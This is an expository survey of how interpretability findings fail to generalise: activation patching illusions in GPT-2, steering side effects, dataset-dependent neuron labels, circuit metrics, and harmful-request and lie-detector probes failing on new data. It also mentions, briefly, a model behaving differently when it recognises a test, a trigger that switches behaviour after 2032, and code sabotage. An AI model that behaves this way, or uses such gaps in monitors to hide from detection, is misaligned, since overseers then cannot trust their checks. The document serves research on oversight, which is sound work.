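Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives some milk to somebody, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already found that a set of attention heads does this task and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues searched automatically for a direction in that MLP that, when patched, would make the model prefer "John". They ran the same search on the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's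 preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it has reversed.

| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activity | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream worked about equally well in all three tests. The direction in the MLP depended mostly on numbers that cannot affect the output, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

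The same mechanism may explain the puzzle about editing facts. Makelov and colleagues found that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT2-XL, a larger model, is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can apparently change a fact through a dormant route in a layer that never stored that fact.

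### Was it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. Wu, Geiger and colleagues got similar numbers in their own runs, so the dispute is about how to interpret the numbers.

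Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that a drop in a model's confidence in the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would score about 50% on the measure in the table without changing the answer. This is true, but GPT-2 Small initially preferred the right name by about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction on the table's measure lowers those odds to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a substantial effect. Makelov and colleagues add that several parts of a model usually contribute to an answer, and that three effects of this size would reverse it.

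Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that would swap two facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The search and the test used the same single pair of facts, so the direction may only produce the other answer for that pair. This criticism seems fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with sentences about Mary and John, where the test used new names, objects and sentence patterns.

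Wu and colleagues' most technical objection is that removing the disconnected part can also make a good direction look bad. In Makelov and colleagues' miniature example, the component has a third number, *c*, which is the normal route from input to output, so patching *c* should count as a success. But they calculate that patching *c* keeps only 20% of its effect after the disconnected part is removed, while patching the misleading diagonal keeps 40%. The test would therefore rank the wrong direction higher.

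The 20% figure arises because they did not rescale the remaining direction to length 1, which the patching formula requires. With that correction, *c* and the diagonal both keep their full effect. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this tiny network, with or without the correction. But the tiny network outputs a single number, while an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small outputs 768, and there the test gave very different results for the two directions.

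Makelov and colleagues accept that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation of a network. The MLP might contain two signals about the names that normally cancel out, in which case a patch along one direction would reveal one of them. They think this unlikely, partly because effective directions appear even with random weights. They advise researchers to look for directions in the residual stream, where information is less able to bypass the patch, and to check more than the final output. A report on a successful patch along one direction should at least also give the effect of patching the whole component. In GPT-2 Small, patching the whole MLP had an effect of −8%, which was a clear reason to doubt the 46.7% effect of patching along one direction.

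Later work has applied this condition to patching in general, not just to one search method. According to Lin and Liu, a causal claim based on patching depends on several assumptions, including that there are no dormant parallel routes.

### Steering one feature can shift several concepts

An intervention can also have the effect its label predicts along with many others. Most steering studies measure only the target concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured several concepts at once in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with four known properties: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment, and subject area. They trained several types of sparse autoencoder on the activity of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

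The features at first looked well separated because most responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over about ten features. The researchers then took the feature that best matched each concept, set it to five times its normal maximum, and used probes on the model's final layer to see which concepts had changed. They scored each feature by dividing its effect on the intended concept by the sum of its effects on all the other concepts. A score of 0.25 means that the side effects added up to four times the intended effect.

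The average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of autoencoder and the training data. Because the side effects are added together, each one may still be smaller than the intended effect. Some features were much more selective than the average, with scores of up to 1.29.

Steering two of the features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so they barely interfered with each other. But each feature shifted several concepts by itself. Showing that two features don't interact is therefore not enough to show that each controls only its own concept.

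Mueller and colleagues used only four concepts, artificial sentences and small models, and they steered strongly, so the side effects may differ in size in the models that overseers judge. The difference between what a feature responds to and what it changes matters more than the size of those effects. Turning up a feature that is active only on harmful requests could increase refusals and also make the model curt or less accurate on harmless questions. An experiment that counts only refusals would miss this, so researchers should also measure behaviours that the feature is not supposed to affect.

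## Testing the explanation on new data and other models

Even an explanation that passes such experiments may fail on other inputs, in another model, or after a change to a setting that seemed unimportant.

### One neuron with three meanings

People often label a neuron or feature by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for the same neurons in BERT, changing only the dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the strongest examples began with a date and described an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who had only the Quora data would have had seemingly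 good evidence that the neuron responded to song titles.

To find out how readily people see such patterns, the researchers had annotators read sets of ten sentences and decide whether the sentences in each set had something in common. Each set contained either the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were strongest examples or a random draw. Two people judged each set.

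| The ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators agreed on far fewer patterns in the random draws, so they weren't just imagining the patterns they saw elsewhere. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four datasets.

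BERT tends to produce similar activity for sentences with similar meanings, so the sentences form clusters, and those that activate a neuron most strongly often come from the same cluster. That cluster changes with the dataset, because the datasets differ so much that a simple classifier could usually tell from BERT's activity which one a sentence came from. Someone who tested the neuron on only one dataset might therefore think that it detects the meaning those sentences share. Similarly, someone who took an altimeter only to England's highest peaks might think that it detects the Lake District, where nearly all of them are, but the highest peaks in Wales are in Snowdonia.

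Pooling the datasets doesn't solve the problem. In 62% of comparisons between two datasets, the ten sentences that most activated the neuron in one dataset all activated it more than any sentence in the other, so a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one dataset.

Some patterns held more widely. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any one dataset, 23–30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, but over 90% of the trends in any one dataset were missing from at least one of the others.

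### What a failed retest can mean

People often say that a result "didn't replicate" when it fails to carry over, which can mean three different things. To tell them apart, we mainly need to know whether anyone repeated the original experiment before changing it.

| Repeat under the original conditions | Test under new conditions | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Not needed | The original result was wrong |
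| Succeeds | Fails | The result holds within a narrower scope |
| Nobody tried | Fails | The new test may differ too much to tell |

The verdict applies to each claim rather than to the whole paper. The Quora sentences that activate neuron 221 most strongly are about songs, so that observation holds for the Quora data. But the broader conclusion that the neuron detects song titles in all text is wrong.

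### Circuits and the method of removal

To score a circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour is left. They can remove a part by setting its activity to zero, replacing it with its average over other prompts, or patching in its activity from one other prompt. The circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 Small originally scored 87%, meaning it kept that share of the full model's preference for the right name.

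*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got some scores above 100% and others below 0%. Cutting individual connections instead of whole parts raised the score, and replacing activity with activity from another prompt instead of an average lowered it.

The score even depended on whether the results were combined before or after dividing. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 1 point on another, while the circuit does so by 2 points on both. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/5, or 80%. Averaging the two separate scores, 50% and 200%, gives 125%.

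The removal methods disagree partly because they test different things. An average preserves what all the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a name, whereas zeros destroy it. A circuit tested with zeros must therefore include the parts that determine that a name is needed. The 87% score is correct only for one removal method and one way of averaging. It also hides a lot of variation, since the circuit matched the full model poorly on many individual prompts.

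Later studies found similar problems. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that activation patching made good scores easier to get than averages did, but produced less complete circuits. Patching can't detect a part whose activity is the same for both prompts, even if the task depends on it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages, a check other researchers could easily copy.

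*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much it matters whether connections are set to zero or replaced with averages. It used a model of the fruit fly's visual system in which each of 604 types of connection could be removed in turn. A quick method for estimating the effects of setting connections to zero had a correlation of only 0.126 with the measured effects of replacing them with averages. A version designed for averages had a correlation of 0.872. Both versions identified the 20 most important connections well (AUROCs of 0.933 and 0.970). A report's list of important parts may therefore be more reliable than the sizes of their effects.

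A circuit may also fail on a reworded version of its own task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared circuits for 136 pairs of task versions in three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one of the two did, and in 7 neither did. One task listed objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. A circuit found with questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Such a circuit can be correct for the questions used to find it, but it would be wrong to call it *the* circuit for the task.

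The opposite mistake is to assume that circuits that look different work differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a word-copying task. Circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but each largely worked on the other's words. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. Repeated searches with words of similar frequency also found different circuits.

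Comparing circuit diagrams is a poor way to judge whether a mechanism carries over. In Rai's experiments, the typical overlap between two circuits was almost the same whether both worked on the other version (0.54) or only one did (0.55). Researchers have to run each circuit on the other's data, keeping only the connections in that circuit. Makou and colleagues found that also keeping the other outgoing connections of the circuit's parts could raise its accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

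### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Companies want probes to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmless instructions and one set of harmful questions. The probes were over 98% accurate on new examples from the same sets, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two sets not used in training.

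The probes had apparently learned the style of the training questions. When the researchers made harmful requests harmless with edits such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged 63–92% of them. Rewording the edited requests fixed most of these errors. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program). A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data.

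These catch rates probably make probes look worse than they are. A probe gives each request a score, and if all the scores are lower on a new dataset, a fixed threshold can miss every harmful request even though they still score higher than harmless ones. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on several datasets, tested them on one left out of training, and measured the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was 0.81. Wang's two probes for a version of the same model caught 7.5% and 29% of HarmBench requests. The set-ups differ in other ways, but narrow training data and a badly placed threshold may explain much of the drop in catch rates.

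Performance still drops on new data. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which the AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower on unfamiliar datasets. They recovered up to 4 points on average by adding an instruction to classify the request and then reading the model's activity. Asking for the label "A" or "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign".

Probes for lies have similar trouble. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from models acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same models playing characters such as a flat-earther. Most existing probes distinguished the true answers from the false ones well. But every false answer followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the character's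 prompt.

In another test, they asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets. They then compared a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
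| Orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.032 means the probe was almost perfectly backwards. It had learned to classify obedience as truth because the two occurred together in its training data.

Whether the role-play test counts against a probe depends on what the probe was meant to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count anything that contradicts the assistant's usual beliefs as a lie, because users see the same false statement either way. Someone who built a probe to detect an intention to deceive could reply that an actor isn't lying, so the test is too different from that purpose to show whether the probe works. A truth probe that scores "[11]" higher than "(13)" is harder to excuse. Its original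 accuracy holds within a narrower scope, but the claim that it detects truth is wrong.

The researchers designed the new probe's training data to remove the confusion with obedience, so its perfect score on that test is less impressive than it looks. On another model, Gemma 4, one older probe scored almost perfectly on that test and two similar tests, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. There are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

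Training probes on more varied data helps. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but one scored about 0.28 on other kinds. Training on all the kinds together gave high scores on every kind, though none was then new to the probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recommends a separate probe for each kind of deception. Choosing the best probe for each kind raised the AUROC by 0.108, while a single universal probe raised it by 0.032, but choosing a probe this way requires knowing in advance which kind of deception to expect.

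### Coffee, coffins and steering

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders using Llama 3.1 8B, and the basic results held. One feature was active on words about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

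Other features had less accurate labels. One had the published label "references to coffee", but testing it on a single well-chosen word, "coffin", was enough to show that the label was wrong. The feature was active on that word too, because it responded to the letters "coff". When the researchers reduced the feature's activity, the model wrote about people at a funeral lowering a "casket".

The effect of steering depended heavily on its strength. Steering with a feature for coffee's effects on health produced mentions of coffee at strength 5, mentions of tea at strength 6 and faulty grammar at strength 8. A tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2.

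Anthropic's claim that features can steer a model therefore still holds, but in fewer cases than its best examples suggest. It is unclear how many fewer, because Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand and say they lacked the resources to test a representative sample. They also couldn't repeat the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, the model Anthropic used, so their failures don't show that Anthropic's own examples were fragile.

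### Can a model report changes to its own activity?

In 2026 Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested whether models can report on their internal activity. He added the pattern for a concept, such as love, to a model's activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model passed only if it said yes, named the concept before its own words could give it away, and remained coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best settings.

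An independent researcher then tried this on Llama 3.1 405B, and the model passed none of 400 trials. Its answers made sense but didn't mention the concept when the added pattern was weak, and mentioned it amid gibberish when the pattern was strong.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Each combination of concept, strength and prompt format had 20 trials, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all 20 only about 1% of the time. But the test used two concepts, different software, a compressed copy of the model, and a model from another company with different training.

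The new test therefore differs too much from Anthropic's to show whether Anthropic's result is right. Outsiders can't check that result by repeating the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights. The new test does count against the broader idea that any large chat model can do this, a possibility Lindsey had left open.

### A procedure for finding where a claim stops

A researcher can look for these problems before publishing:

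1. Repeat the original result. If it fails under the original conditions, there is no point in testing its scope. If it succeeds, a later failure is informative.

2. Hold out a whole dataset of a different kind, and write down the label or train the probe before looking at it. A random fifth of the original data has the same quirks as the rest, which is why Wang's probes looked so good. Report each dataset separately. In David and Fomin's tests on Llama, an instruction to read the message carefully hardly changed the average AUROC but cut it from 0.83 to 0.63 on one dataset. The number of datasets also matters more than the number of examples. A probe that works on nine new datasets out of nine could still fail on up to 28% of such datasets, at 95% confidence.

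3. Search for counterexamples in both directions. For a coffee feature, try "coffin" and also drinks that the label should cover. For a probe, find something that usually accompanies the concept, such as obedience in the case of truth, and build examples in which the two conflict.

4. Change prompts and settings one at a time, including the removal method and the strength of steering. Give the range of results instead of the best one. If the search for a circuit involves chance, run it several times and keep the connections that appear in most runs.

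5. Try a second model, or at least a second copy trained in the same way. Dhawan ran one circuit search on 50 trained versions of the fly model, and it met its target in only 25.

6. State where the claim stops. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) does this well. Its method for predicting side effects also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, but what carried over depended on the model. The paper therefore concludes that the new test supports its "method-level claim but not a universal mechanism-level claim". An overseer who reads this knows that the method may be worth trying on another model, but that its findings about one model may not apply to the next.

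## Stating how much of the network is left unexplained

A claim can hold on every dataset and model researchers try and still cover only a small part of what a network computes. When overseers ask how much of a model its developers understand, the answer is often a percentage. That percentage is meaningless unless the developers say what it is a percentage of, and researchers use at least five different denominators.

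### A percentage of what?

The simplest measure is the share of neurons with a readable label. To label a neuron, a person or an AI model looks at the inputs that activate it and tries to describe in a few words what they have in common. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. But Bolukbasi's annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in neurons, so a report should also give the share of random directions that get a readable label.

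For a sparse autoencoder, researchers usually report the share of activity it reconstructs, meaning how closely the rebuilt activity matches the original. A high share doesn't guarantee that the features are right. On Korznikov's artificial data, it was about 71%, although the autoencoders had found less than a tenth of the known features. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an autoencoder not limited to a few features at a time could more or less copy the activity, which would reconstruct nearly 100% of it without explaining any of it.

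Researchers can also measure how much performance remains after they remove everything that seems unimportant, as they do when they score circuits. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that has many of its neurons arranged in groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token (a word or part of a word). They removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts being used. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

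That 92.2% leaves out an always-on expert, which the researchers didn't touch. When inneratom-ai (2026) counted it in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the share of active neurons that the model kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12% for the same rise in loss. All three figures are correct, but none of them measures whether anyone understands the remaining neurons.

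Some papers convert the loss into a score called *loss recovered*, which makes almost any method look good. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0, but rises to 2.4 when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activity at one layer, and to 10 when zeros replace it. The autoencoder has recovered (10 − 2.4)/(10 − 2.0), or 95%, of the loss. Yet a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 can worsen predictions as much as removing most of the computing power used in training. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

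Coverage can also mean the share of prompts on which an analysis succeeds. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used *attribution graphs*, diagrams of how features influence each other as the model produces one answer. The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose these prompts themselves, so the rate could be higher or lower in ordinary use. According to the paper, even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

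Finally, researchers can measure how much behaviour an explanation predicts. Tigges and colleagues gave an AI judge a written description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. If the judge errs 5% of the time on both kinds of passage and the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, then among 100,000 ordinary passages the judge will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be right. The description may still be good, but the 95% figure doesn't measure how much of the neuron's behaviour it predicts in ordinary use.

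### Features missing from the dictionary

When researchers report that they have labelled 95% of the features, they mean 95% of the features in the dictionary, which may be missing things that the network uses. Leask and others (2025) inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that the smaller one lacked about a third of them.

Suppose a team labels 9,500 of the 10,000 features in a small dictionary, or 95%. A second team then trains a dictionary of 30,000 features on the same model, and 10,000 of them are new. The first team's labels are still as good, but its 95% figure never covered those 10,000 features, and the team could not have learned this from its own results. The larger dictionary doesn't provide a fixed total for calculating the percentage either, because an even larger one might contain more features.

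The missing features are also likely to be rare. Training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activity well on average, and learning a feature that appears once in a million tokens improves that average very little. This is no problem for a researcher studying what the network usually does, but an overseer may be looking for exactly such a feature.

Lin and Liu list the assumptions researchers need before they can treat features as causes. One is completeness, which means that the dictionary captures every feature that affects the output. Lin and Liu searched the text of ten papers and found that none had a section setting out its assumptions. They picked the ten by hand, so this doesn't show how common the omission is.

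### What a high average can hide

Suppose an explanation correctly predicts what a model will do on 99.9% of prompts, which would be far better than any explanation researchers have for a large language model. If the model receives ten million prompts a day, the explanation is wrong on 10,000 of them. If the model does something dangerous on one prompt in 100,000, that happens 100 times a day, and all 100 cases could be among the 10,000 misses. Even an explanation that was 99.999% accurate could miss every dangerous case, because it would still be wrong on 100 prompts a day.

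If the misses fell at random, only one dangerous prompt in a thousand would be among them, or about one every ten days. But researchers build explanations from the behaviour they see most, and a rare behaviour may use parts of the network that are inactive the rest of the time. So the misses will tend to cluster where the model does something unusual.

Checking a random sample is unlikely to reveal the problem. A sample of 10,000 prompts is large enough to confirm that the explanation is about 99.9% accurate, but it has only a 9.5% chance of containing a dangerous case. To have a 95% chance, the researchers would need about 300,000 prompts, and they would also have to recognise the case.

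In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about work at the Alignment Research Center, Hilton (2025) discusses behaviours too rare for random sampling to detect. They matter because they can become much more common when conditions change. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The abnormal behaviour would almost never appear before then, but could appear on every prompt afterwards. Hilton argues that looking inside the model is more promising here than testing it from outside, although his team's experiments on language models used small models with one to four layers.

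Average loss hides rare failures in the same way. If a model's loss is 2.0 (using natural logarithms), a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. If the increase is spread evenly, the probability the model gives to each correct next token falls by about 6%. If the whole increase occurs in 1% of the tokens, the probability of the correct token in those places falls about 330-fold, but the reported rise is still 2.9%.

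A researcher who knows which behaviours worry the overseer can collect examples of them and report coverage on those examples separately. If there are no examples, the researcher can at least describe the misses. An overseer would learn much more from knowing that 9,000 of the 10,000 misses are in Welsh than from another decimal place in the coverage figure.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

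In October 2026, an essay by Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started a public argument about how much of a network people can read. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the view he now rejects.

That view came largely from InceptionV1, an image model from 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic* because it seems to have several unrelated meanings. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones if those concepts rarely interfere with each other. If the packing is arbitrary, labelling neurons is hopeless, and researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts first.

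Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to a Chinese news article, Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets from a fireboat activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The old reading relied on pictures that a program had adjusted to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training images included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these pictures, and researchers mistook them for what the neuron detects. The new method keeps the artificial pictures closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and it also shows what suppresses it.

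The fireboat is the best part of this evidence because it shows that "V shape" also fits things that resemble neither cats nor cars. Anyone can think up a label that covers cats and cars after seeing both.

Cammarata also retracts the circuit that he and Chris Olah had presented as an example of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. Leiphone reports that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. In another experiment, Cammarata cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. Superposition predicts that the ten neurons would do a jumble of the old jobs, but they did broader versions of those jobs. For instance, one neuron detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different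 angles.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's messy last layer on ordinary design problems. When he fixed these without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret, up from almost none.

For language models, he argues that a neuron's meanings branch off from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only the preceding words.

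### How the claim fared on language models

The idea of studying neurons directly was not new. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons do as well as autoencoder features for explanations with few parts. In Goodfire's companion paper, published in November, Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in their model have either a single role or one role that matters far more than the others, though they accept that some are polysemantic. Using written descriptions of neurons, an AI could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

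Support also came from two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. It added "John" to the output in both cases, a connection that is easy to miss if one looks only at what makes the neuron fire. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

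inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is higher, at about 286,000 per token compared with about 14,000. If 3% of those neurons were unexplained in both models, the small model would use about 420 unexplained neurons on each token and the large one about 8,600. An overseer told that coverage was 97% for both models might not realise that the large one uses about twenty times as many unexplained neurons.

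testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The post proposes repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a baseline that any explanation of a model's behaviour should beat, which is simply reading the prompt.

### 99% of one thing and 0.01% of another

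The essay attracted attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports less enthusiastic replies from three other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture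 of the field.

A reader who sees only "99%" and "less than 0.01%" will conclude that somebody must be badly wrong. But the figures refer to different things:

| Figure | Network | What it is a share of | What counts as understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100% (Cammarata) | An improved version of a 2014 image model | Neurons in the last layer | The neuron is easy to interpret |
| About 90% (Cammarata) | Qwen3-32B, a language model | Neuron poles in preliminary audits | The pole has one main job, often with small related ones |
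| Under 0.01% (Hilton) | The top AI models | Their inner workings | Not defined in the reported remark |

Both kinds of figure could be true of the same network. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 10,000 neurons each, and every neuron in the first connects to every neuron in the second, which makes 100 million connections. If researchers have labelled 9,000 neurons in each layer and worked out 100 circuits of 100 connections each, they can read 90% of the neurons but have explained only 10,000 connections, or 0.01%. These numbers are invented, and Hilton may have had something else in mind. His figure is best taken as an expert's judgement of how far the field has to go, since it isn't clear how anyone would measure it.

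Cammarata is more careful than many of his readers. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, which concedes part of Potts's point. He says that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing", and that his closer checks used fairly small samples. He would have preferred no overall score, but early reviewers felt lost without a rough number. According to *Media Monitor*, he also says that some people have taken his claims too far, that the news is not a full solution, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter. The Leiphone headline says that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible, but it leaves out both the last layer and the image model.

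Cammarata seems to be right on the narrower question. The cat-and-car neuron was the most famous example of arbitrary packing, and the people who studied it now appear to have misread it. But an overseer who learns that most neurons have a sensible label still doesn't know what the model will do when thousands of them act together.

### When partial understanding is enough

Coverage may be the wrong thing to ask for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now pick a problem that matters for safety and measure progress on a *proxy task*, a test that stands in for the real problem. They start with simple methods such as prompting, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and recommend designing new ones only when those fail. In a talk about the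 change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) points to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet behaves differently when it recognises a test, in which simple steering proved more effective than complex methods.

On this view, an explanation is measured against the job it is used for. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, judges neurons this way. They picked neurons that seemed relevant to harmful text and used them as detectors, with no further training. The neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company choosing a filter needs to know the detectors' error rates, but it can ignore the rest of the network.

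A partial explanation can be enough when someone can check the result without relying on the explanation. People can test a filter on labelled examples. Likewise, if a tool suggests that a model is sabotaging code, people can read the code to check, even if the tool covers only a tiny part of the network.

Ruling out a fault is much harder. Nanda is optimistic that interpretability can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little", in a remark that Henry (2026) quotes in *Whatever the Odds*. A small calculation shows why. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is 90% likely to be safe. A tool covers a share *c* of the faults the model might have, weighted by how likely they are. It always finds a fault in that share and never raises a false alarm. If it finds something, the model is unsafe. If it finds nothing, the probability that the model is safe becomes

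0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × (1 − *c*)).

With *c* at 10%, that is 90.9%, so the search has barely changed anything. With *c* at 50% it is 94.7%, and with *c* at 99% it is 99.9%. How much reassurance an overseer can take from the search therefore depends heavily on its coverage of possible faults. None of the usual measures gives this coverage, and a tool that reads 90% of the neurons might cover 10% of the faults.

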